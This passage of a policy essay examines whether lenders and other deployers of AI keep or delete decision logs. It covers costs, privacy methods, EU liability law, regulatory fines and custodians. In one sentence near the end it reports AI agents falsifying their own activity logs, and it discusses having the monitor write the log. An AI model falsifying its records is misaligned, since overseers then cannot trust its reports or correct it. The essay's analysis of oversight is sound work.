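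A provider's promise not to keep prompts or answers is a sensible way for a lender to stop applicants' bank statements from accumulating at another company. But the promise binds only the provider, and the lender can still save the prompt it wrote and the answer it received. The AI Act will require each company to keep the logs under its own control, and the lender can comply by storing its own copy. It would break that requirement if it took the provider's promise as a reason to keep nothing itself.

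The lender can't save anything the provider doesn't send, such as a full reasoning trace. If the lender later blames the provider's model for a bad summary, the provider will have no record of its own to compare with the lender's copy.

A court may also be able to order a company that stores nothing to start keeping records. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued the operators of TorrentSpy, a file-search site that kept no logs of its visitors' requests. A California magistrate judge ruled that the requests were discoverable because they passed briefly through the server's working memory, and ordered the operators to start saving them with visitors' internet addresses masked. This data was central to the studios' claim, so a judge might not go as far in an ordinary loan dispute.

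### What a log reveals

An applicant learns about one outcome from a refusal letter. A competitor who saw the log behind it could learn the wording of the prompt, the data sources, the cut-off and every change the lender made, and a fraudster could learn which figures to fake.

Someone with enough scores can reconstruct a model even from the scores alone, as Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 12 inputs plus a constant. A competitor could find those 13 unknown numbers from 13 suitably varied records with exact scores. Rounded scores or a more complicated model would require more records. The US Chamber of Commerce's worry about disclosing scores is therefore reasonable for a large set of records, but a single applicant would have only one equation, which is not enough to solve for 13 unknowns.

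Trade secrecy is a poor reason to delete a log, because a company can control who reads it instead. Companies don't delete their source code to keep it secret. In a US lawsuit, a protective order can restrict material to named lawyers and experts, forbid copying, keep court filings sealed and require everyone to return or destroy the material afterwards. OpenAI let the newspapers inspect its training data only on its own laptops, in one room in San Francisco. The newspapers say they had to make numerous trips across the country as a result. An expert who has read a clever prompt may remember it, so a judge may also bar the expert from working for competitors for a time.

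Security is a better reason to delete records, because a protective order does not stop hackers from stealing them. The record of a tool call can include passwords and access keys, which the lender should remove before saving it. Fraud rules are harder to leave out, since reviewers may need to know which rule flagged an applicant. The lender could log a rule number and keep the rule's text somewhere more secure.

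### The cost of a million records

Suppose a lender makes one million decisions a year and saves 2 megabytes for each. PDF bank statements take up 1.5 megabytes, the credit file 0.3, and everything else, including the language model's text, 0.2. The lender would save 2 terabytes a year. With a three-year retention period and a backup, it would eventually store 12 terabytes. Amazon's standard cloud storage has long had a list price of about 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, so this would cost about $3,300 a year.

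Other costs are much larger. The figures for labour below are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 12 terabytes | $3,300 |
| Review | Staff read 5,000 files for 10 minutes each, at $60 an hour | $50,000 |
| Security | One engineer | $200,000 |
| Legal search | Reviewers check 50,000 records at 50 an hour, at $80 an hour | $80,000 |

The total is about $333,000, or 33 cents per decision, and storage makes up 1% of it. If an AI agent took thirty steps for each decision and saved 400 kilobytes at each step, storage would rise to about $20,000, still only 2 cents per decision.

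The high share for legal work is realistic. *Where the Money Goes* (RAND, 2012) studied 57 lawsuits involving large companies and found that review made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. AI has probably made review cheaper since then. Arguments between lawyers can add to the bill. The newspapers say there were at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings in their dispute with OpenAI before they asked for sanctions.

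A large lender can't use storage costs to justify deleting the applicant's two income figures. It has a stronger case for limiting what lawyers must search, but it can do that by organising records so that staff can retrieve one applicant's file without reading everyone else's. It must also pay someone to secure its customers' data whether or not it keeps old logs, so not all of the $200,000 is a cost of keeping them.

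The cost argument is stronger for small deployers. A credit union that makes 2,000 loan decisions a year would pay $100 per decision for the same engineer. It could pay its software supplier to keep the log instead, but the supplier might be its opponent in a later dispute about what went wrong.

### Writing for an unwelcome reader

Records can also discourage people from saying what they think. Suppose a loan officer notices that the model keeps scoring night-shift nurses too low. He may not write this down if he expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read it, and the lender loses a useful warning. For similar reasons, managers might avoid commissioning a test of the model.

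The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), writing that people who expect others to publish their remarks "may well temper candor". It still ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes, because a criminal court needed them.

Knowing that someone will read the record can also improve a decision. In a review of psychological research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock found that people tend to think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to justify how they decide to someone whose views they don't know. People who find out only after deciding are more likely to defend the decision they have already made. An officer who knew he had to write two sentences about each refusal might therefore read the file more closely.

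The candour argument applies to people's discussions, not to automatic logs. The model received the income as 5,200 whether or not anyone expected to read the log. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes a similar distinction. It protects certain reports about errors that hospitals send to safety organisations, but not the patient's own medical record. A lender could likewise have a good case for keeping its officers' discussion of the model's faults confidential, but a weak case for deleting the score and the inputs.

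### Ways to keep less

A lender can choose among several methods between keeping everything and deleting it.

| Method | What remains | What the lender or applicant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The record with personal details blanked out | Any evidence among those details |
| Separate identities | The record under a code number, with the list of names elsewhere | Some privacy, because other details may identify her |
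| Destroyable keys | An encrypted record | The whole content once the key is gone |
| Hash only | A code that can confirm a matching copy | The content, unless someone else has it |
| Independent custodian | A copy outside the lender's reach | Money, and some security because thieves have another target |
| Different periods | Some fields for years, others for weeks | Whatever turns out to matter in the deleted fields |

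Redaction can remove a fact that someone needs. Particle's *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* describes the newspapers' allegation that OpenAI made billions of redactions, hiding the names of news outlets and journalists. Even two billion redactions would average 100 per conversation. A program that blanks out people's names protects strangers' privacy in most chats, but it also removes journalists' bylines, which are evidence in a copyright case. Software that blanked out every income would likewise remove evidence the loan applicant needs.

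*Separating identities* preserves more of the record. Analysts could study refusals labelled with code numbers while another team holds the list linking those numbers to people. But Latanya Sweeney estimated in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) that postcode, sex and date of birth could single out 87% of Americans. Replacing the date of birth with an age band would help, but it would make some tests for age discrimination less precise.

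With *destroyable keys*, the lender encrypts each applicant's data under a separate key. Destroying that key makes every copy of the data unreadable, including backups, and a hash chain computed from the encrypted entries stays intact. But a lender could also destroy a key to get rid of evidence against itself.

A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 reduces this risk by splitting the key. In a toy version, the key is 7, and the lender draws the line y = 7 + 4x. It keeps the point (1, 11), gives (2, 15) to an outside custodian and (3, 19) to a regulator, and erases the original key. Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, which is the value of y where x is zero. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so no holder can read the file alone. The lender also can't make the file unreadable by destroying its own point, because the other two holders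 can still recover the key. When the retention period ends, two of the three holders must destroy their points to make the file unreadable.

Keeping only a hash works badly for short data. If incomes are recorded in whole hundreds up to $200,000, there are about 2,000 possible values, and a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. Adding a long secret number before hashing prevents this, but the lender then has to keep that number for later checks. A hash is more useful for a bank statement, which nobody could guess. If the applicant still has her copy, an investigator can hash it to confirm that it is the same file the lender received.

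An independent custodian helps stop the lender from secretly deleting or altering the record. But the lender may still have legal control of the record, and so may have to produce it in a lawsuit.

Keeping different fields for different periods seems the best starting point for most lenders. A lender could keep the income figures, score, model version, cut-off and officer's actions for five years, to match the time a US applicant has to sue, and delete the bank statements after six months. If the language model misread a statement and nobody noticed until the eighth month, the applicant might still be able to get another copy from her bank, but only the lender is likely to have a copy of the officer's screen.

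### Checking whether the stated reason is the real one

In a letter to Wang, the newspapers suing OpenAI called the company's privacy argument "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). A company can care about privacy and also be glad that certain records are gone, so its conduct is usually better evidence of its motives than its explanation is.

One way to test these objections is to check whether the company keeps the same data for its own purposes. Axon tracked AI-written police reports internally when its customers couldn't list them. The newspapers allege that OpenAI had already built a searchable collection of de-identified chats while it was telling the court how hard such work would be. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the newspapers' motion, puts the collection at about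 78 million conversations. If the allegation is true, it weakens the burden argument more than the privacy argument, because using chats inside OpenAI exposes users less than giving them to an opponent. A lender that keeps loan applications for two years to train its next model would find it harder to explain why privacy requires it to delete the audit copy after 30 days.

The choice of which fields to delete can also show whether privacy is the real reason. If the lender deletes the model version and the officer's viewing time but keeps bank statements for marketing, privacy can't be the reason. Another check, based on Wang's question in January 2025, is whether the company will accept a less destructive solution. A lender that objects to the cost of storage but turns down a custodian that someone else would pay for probably has another objection.

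A 60-day retention limit looks more innocent if the lender adopted it years before any complaint than if it did so a week after a lawyer's letter. Even in the second case, an investigator should look for a record of who changed the setting and why, because an engineer who had never heard of the letter may have changed it to free up disk space.

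## Rules that would make keeping records the cheaper choice

In the earlier cost model, a lender that fixes its faults and keeps its records pays $0.4 million a year, while one that fixes its faults but soon deletes its records gains $0.24 million. Deleting pays better because fewer of the 40 people wrongly refused win their $200,000 claims. Lawmakers could close this $0.64 million gap by making a missing record count against the firm in court, by fining firms for missing records, or by limiting how claimants may use the records that exist. They could also stop firms from deciding when to delete records.

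### When a missing record counts against the firm

Since 1946, US wage law has put employers who don't keep records at a disadvantage in court. Employers must record the hours their staff work. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery*, the Supreme Court held that if an employer hasn't done so, workers may prove their hours with a reasonable estimate, which the employer then has to disprove.

The rule decided a class action in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted pay for the time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time, so the workers' expert filmed hundreds of changes and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in some departments and about 21 in another. Tyson objected that each worker took a different amount of time. The Court still let more than 3,000 workers rely on the averages, because each could have used the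 same estimate in an individual suit. It left a $2.9 million verdict in place. A lender that never recorded how its officers used the score makes much the same argument as Tyson when it says that each refusal was an individual matter.

The effect of such a rule on the lender depends on how many wrongly refused people win without records. If 10% win, deleting records early costs the lender $0.4 million, the same as keeping them. At 15%, six of the 40 people win, and deleting costs $0.8 million. A lender that never records anything was already no better off at the original 2% than one that kept its records, so any increase makes it worse off, and at 10% it pays $2 million. A mild presumption is therefore enough to discourage a lender from operating without records, but not from deleting them early.

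The wage cases show that courts can apply this kind of rule, but we can't tell from them how much it changes behaviour, because employers need to know people's hours for payroll anyway.

### The EU's new evidence rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) brings a version of the idea to AI. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.)

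Suppose a hospital's AI system sets a patient's insulin dose, and an overdose injures him. He sues the developer. Under Article 9, he first has to present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, such as his glucose readings and the dose he received. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the developer to present the evidence in a form the patient can understand. According to the recitals, which explain the articles, this may mean compiling new documents from the available evidence.

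Article 10 gives the developer a reason to comply. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the injury is also of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. The developer may rebut both presumptions.

The patient has three other routes to a presumption. First, the court presumes a defect if he shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. Under the recitals, this includes a product that lacks legally required means of logging. Second, the court presumes a defect if he shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused his injury, as when a glass bottle explodes. Third, if proving his case is excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because he would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, he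 has to show only that a defect, or its role in his injury, is likely.

The gap is in the words "at the defendant's disposal". If the developer deleted the log on schedule a month before the patient complained, it can hand over everything it has and still leave him without the evidence. The recital on logging doesn't clearly help him, because it concerns products that can't log, and this one could. Unless the overdose was plainly a malfunction, he would have to rely on the excessive-difficulty route and hope the judge gave weight to the deletion. The directive leaves it to national law to set other penalties for failing to disclose.

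Under section 630h of the German Civil Code, a court presumes that a doctor did not take an essential measure if he did not record it or did not keep the file for the required ten years. The rule works because another section specifies what doctors must record and how long they must keep it.

The directive does not compensate the loan applicant for being refused, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents: the company that sells one under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The directive also does not apply to most deployers, though a hospital that built its own system, or substantially modified someone else's, could count as a manufacturer.

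A companion proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have come closer to her case. Courts could have ordered deployers of high-risk systems, as well as developers, to disclose or preserve evidence, and could have presumed a breach of duty if they refused. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers split over bringing back AI liability rules* (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The AI Act requires logs, but it creates no presumption in a claimant's favour when the log is missing.

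### How far the member states have got

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on the deadline, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive doesn't normally bind one private party against another until national law adopts it, so claimants in the late countries may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

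The national versions also differ. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had proposed wording that might make the excessive-difficulty presumption easier to use. That wording may conflict with the directive. Belgium's government acknowledged that the disclosure duty goes beyond existing Belgian law on producing documents.

The main objection is that a firm could lose a case it deserved to win. In a submission published by the Bundestag (2026), Germany's chambers of commerce asked legislators to keep the disclosure rules procedurally fair. If a fire destroys a lender's files, people may bring weak claims that the lender can no longer rebut. The German government's reasons for its bill, also published by the Bundestag, list comparable disclosure rules in competition, copyright and patent law, so German courts have some practice in limiting them. A law could also excuse accidental loss of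 records that happened despite reasonable care. It shouldn't excuse routine deletion within the required period, or a firm could avoid the presumption by setting a short deletion schedule.

That required period has to be definite. Under the directive, a manufacturer can face a claim for ten years after selling a product, or for 25 years if an injury emerges slowly. The AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months. A firm that didn't know which period applied might keep everything for 25 years.

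### Fines without proof of harm

A regulator can also fine a firm for the missing record itself. In the model, keeping records becomes the cheaper choice only if the expected fine exceeds $0.64 million a year. If the regulator catches one deleting lender in 20 each year, the actual fine has to exceed $12.8 million. Smaller claims lower this threshold. If each successful claimant won only $15,000, deleting would save the lender $48,000 a year, and a fine of just under $1 million would be enough at the same detection rate.

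US financial regulators have tried on a large scale to make keeping records cheaper than failing to keep them. Brokers must keep their business messages for at least three years, but many employees were using WhatsApp and personal texts, which their firms did not save. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the bank paid another $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In September 2022, the two agencies announced penalties of about $1.8 billion against other Wall Street firms. By late 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties, and the CFTC had imposed more than $1 billion. Neither agency had to show what the missing messages contained or that any customer had lost money.

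Many firms had to hire outside consultants under their settlements, and banks bought software to archive messages from phones. Morgan Stanley docked employees' pay, in some cases by more than $1 million, the *Financial Times* reported in 2023. It is hard to tell whether business talk returned to recorded channels, because nobody can readily count unsaved messages. An employee who switches from texting to an unrecorded phone call also complies with the rule without leaving a record.

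Missing AI decision records would be easier to find. An inspector could choose 50 refusal letters at random and ask for the record behind each one. If the lender had deleted a tenth of its records, the chance that all 50 would still exist would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this works only if someone carries out the inspection. Colorado's attorney general received funding for less than half an extra employee and must often give a company 60 days to fix a violation, so the expected fine in Colorado is probably close to zero.

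Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected in September 2024 that the agency was pursuing a standard of perfection that firms could not meet. They were commenting on the case of Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported its own failures and paid no fine. Their objection is strong for stray texts, since a firm can't watch every phone, but weaker for an automatic log, which a lender's engineers switch on once to cover every application. A sensible penalty would still treat a short outage differently from a decision to delete records, and would spare firms that report their own gaps. Our applicant would receive nothing from such a penalty, because the fine goes to the government.

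### Protecting the search for faults

A law could also make records less dangerous to keep by barring claimants from using those that a lender kept for finding faults. The share of claimants who win with records would fall from 10% to 2%, and a lender that kept its records would gain $0.24 million, the same as if it deleted them. Protection alone can't make keeping records more profitable than deleting them, because deletion already gives the lender the same low rate of claims.

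Aviation is the usual model, but it combines legal protection for recordings with a duty to make them. Airliners must carry a cockpit voice recorder, and pilots accept being recorded partly because the law limits who may listen. US accident investigators may publish the relevant parts of a transcript but not the audio. In a lawsuit, a judge may release more only under a protective order, and only after reviewing the material privately and deciding that a party could not get a fair trial without it.

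Even a well-protected record can be too short. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, investigators found nothing useful on the voice recorder because it kept only the last two hours and nobody had switched it off before it recorded over the event. Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders that May.

Who receives near-miss reports can affect whether people file them. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports in 1976. It removes the names and sends each reporter a dated slip as proof of filing. If the FAA later learns of the violation from other evidence, it generally waives the penalty, provided the pilot reported within ten days and the mistake was inadvertent and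 involved no crime or accident. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Because the reports are voluntary, nobody can use them to calculate how often a mistake happens, or say what share of aviation's safety gains they produced.

Hospitals have a privilege for the reports they send to patient safety organisations under the 2005 Act. In a 2019 survey by the US health department's inspector general, more than half of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent later harm, though this is the hospitals' opinion rather than a measured fall in injuries. Hospitals have also tried to stretch the privilege to cover incident reports that state law required them to make, but the supreme courts of Kentucky (2014) and Florida (2017) refused to allow this.

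Protection can leave injured people with less money, so its fairness depends on what the lender would have done without it. If the lender would have kept its records open, full protection costs wrongly refused applicants $0.64 million a year, which the lender saves. If it would have deleted the records, applicants lose nothing, because they would not have had them to use. If it would never have logged at all, protection spares 60 people a wrongful refusal, while only 1.2 fewer people win compensation. Lawmakers can't observe which of these the lender would have done, and the lender has an incentive to misstate it.

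A narrower rule would avoid most of this problem by protecting the engineers' analysis of what went wrong but leaving the decision record open. Our applicant could then prove that the model received 5,200, but could not demand the memo where an engineer admitted that the team should have tested the import program. If this lowered the success rate from 10% to 7%, keeping records would cost the lender $0.16 million. That is still worse for the lender than deleting them, unless another rule makes deletion more expensive.

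There is also some evidence that openness costs less than lawyers fear. From 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals told patients about harmful errors and offered compensation. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and that the average cost of a lawsuit also fell. The study had no comparison hospital, so claims may have been falling for other reasons. A lender that contacted the 90 people it should have approved might likewise settle with most of them by offering the loan they had wanted.

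### Putting the log in other hands

If somebody else holds the log, the lender can't delete it early. In the model, the lender can then either keep records or never make them, and each option costs $0.4 million. A custodian's fee of $50,000 a year would make keeping records the more expensive option, so custody works only if some other rule requires the lender to make them.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices crashed and recovered within minutes, and regulators needed months to reconstruct the trading. The SEC then required exchanges and brokers to report every order to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. An investigator can now follow an order from one firm to another without asking either for its files. The database's 2025 budget was roughly $250 million, and the industry has fought in court over who should pay. Critics also worried that storing so many investors' details in one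 place would attract attackers, and in 2025 the SEC stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years. An outside custodian of loan-decision records could avoid that problem by never receiving applicants' names.

A regulator or a paid custodian could hold a lender's log instead of the software company. A regulator is independent of both the lender and the software company, though many firms would dislike giving it a permanent view of their decisions. A paid custodian is independent only if the lender can't easily replace it. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about supervisors for AI laboratories, suggest asking who can fire the supervisor, and they want a pooled fund to pay it so that no laboratory pays its own supervisor. They also want the system that monitors an AI agent to write the agent's log. Agents have already falsified their own activity logs, in OpenAI's incident this summer.

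### Buyers and insurers

A customer can require records without waiting for a law. In June 2023, US State Department analysts discovered from their logs that hackers were reading officials' email on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft supplied that type of log only to customers with a more expensive licence, so many other victims could not have seen the same signs. After US officials criticised this, Microsoft agreed to give more customers the logs at no extra charge and extended its standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. Few deployers have the US government's bargaining power, but they can benefit from it, because a supplier may find it easier to change the product for everyone.

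The EU's model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI include automatic logging. Rosenbacke and colleagues want governments to go further and refuse to buy from any supplier that can't say who inside the company can stop a system and who outside it checks the system. For lenders, the important buyers are the companies that purchase their loans. Since March 2026, Freddie Mac, one of the two main buyers of US mortgages, has required lenders that use AI to have a framework for governing it. This requirement covers policies and oversight more than records of individual decisions, but Freddie Mac could also require those records.

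In the model, a buyer has to make records worth more than $0.64 million a year to the lender. The threat of losing Freddie Mac's business would easily be enough for a large lender that depends on selling its mortgages, but it would have no effect on a lender that keeps its loans.

Insurers want fewer wrongful refusals, but they also pay the claims. An insurer covering the lender in the model would pay out $0.8 million a year if the lender kept its records and $0.16 million if the lender deleted them, so a lender that deletes its records would get the lower premium. A presumption at 15% would reverse this, because the insurer would then pay $1.2 million for the lender without records. Insurance can therefore reinforce a rule about missing evidence, but probably can't replace one.

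Some insurers already want logs to work out what happened. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, ties its cover for AI agents to a standard called AIUC-1, which includes logging what the model does. Other insurers are leaving the market, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to add standard wording to business liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI. A firm with that exclusion has to pay those claims itself, so it has as much reason to delete its logs as the lender in the model.

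### Useless logs, careful wording and small firms

If firms can lose a case over a missing record, nervous ones will save everything. Claimants would then face millions of unsorted log lines, and engineers would struggle to find the few that matter. The automated auditor had this problem on a much smaller scale, finding less than half the evidence in unsorted files. A rule should therefore test whether a firm can retrieve the record of a decision about one named person within a few days, not how much it has stored. The directive's requirement that evidence be understandable helps, but it applies only once somebody has sued.

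Firms may also start writing their records to satisfy a judge. An officer who must justify each refusal could paste in "I reviewed all relevant information" 200 times a day. This is less of a problem for records a system saves automatically before anyone can edit them, which is the idea behind California's rule on first drafts of police reports. An inspector could check the officer's own words against the log. If the officer pasted that sentence into a file he had open for 40 seconds, without opening the bank statements, the sentence is evidence against him.

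Small deployers have the most legitimate complaint. Even large organisations find logging hard. The US Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 federal agencies had missed a deadline for meeting the government's logging standard. A small credit union has far fewer staff, and a fixed fine of $12.8 million could close it. Fines should depend on a firm's size, and suppliers should have to build a working log and an export function into the product. Al-Refai and colleagues look to aviation and car safety, where regulators and standards bodies grade the evidence they require. Similarly, a tool that sorts loan enquiries could need a much shorter record than one that refuses loans.

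### Matching the rules to the liability argument

The table shows the lender's yearly cost under each rule, with everything else in the model unchanged. A minus sign means a gain.

| Rule | Keep records, fix faults | Log, fix, soon delete | Never record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | $0.4m | −$0.24m | $0.4m |
| 15% win when records are missing | $0.4m | $0.8m | $3m |
| Expected fine of $0.7m | $0.4m | $0.46m | $1.1m |
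| Full protection for kept records | −$0.24m | −$0.24m | $0.4m |
| Custodian at $50,000 a year | $0.45m | Impossible | $0.4m |
| Buyer's business worth $0.7m | −$0.3m | −$0.24m | $0.4m |
| 10% win when records are missing, and the firm's fault analysis is protected | $0.16m | $0.4m | $2m |

The last row combines two rules that don't work alone. A presumption that only equalises the odds leaves the lender indifferent between keeping and deleting records, and if the only rule is one protecting the lender's analysis, the lender is still better off deleting them. Together, the two rules make keeping records $0.24 million cheaper than deleting them. The combination needs a weaker presumption than the 15% rule does, and it doesn't hide the decision record from the applicant.

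The argument against keeping records is that claimants can demand them and that they help claimants more than they help the firm. Protecting the analysis answers the part of the first concern that discourages firms from looking for faults. A presumption weakens the second because a missing record then helps claimants too. A buyer can outweigh that disadvantage by making records valuable to the firm for other reasons.

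The third premise is that courts rarely punish a firm for a record it never made. Changing that requires a law that lists which records firms must make. Without such a list, neither a judge nor an inspector can tell whether a missing record was required. With one, a presumption against the firm suits large claims like the insulin overdose, where the patient has good reason to sue. Refused loans call for a fine instead, because most people who are refused will never sue.

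The fourth premise, that engineers can get most of a log's value before deleting it, may still hold under these rules. It matters less, though, if firms must keep logs for a set period and a presumption or a fine backs up that requirement. Where a firm has already deleted logs too soon, an outside custodian can enforce the retention period.
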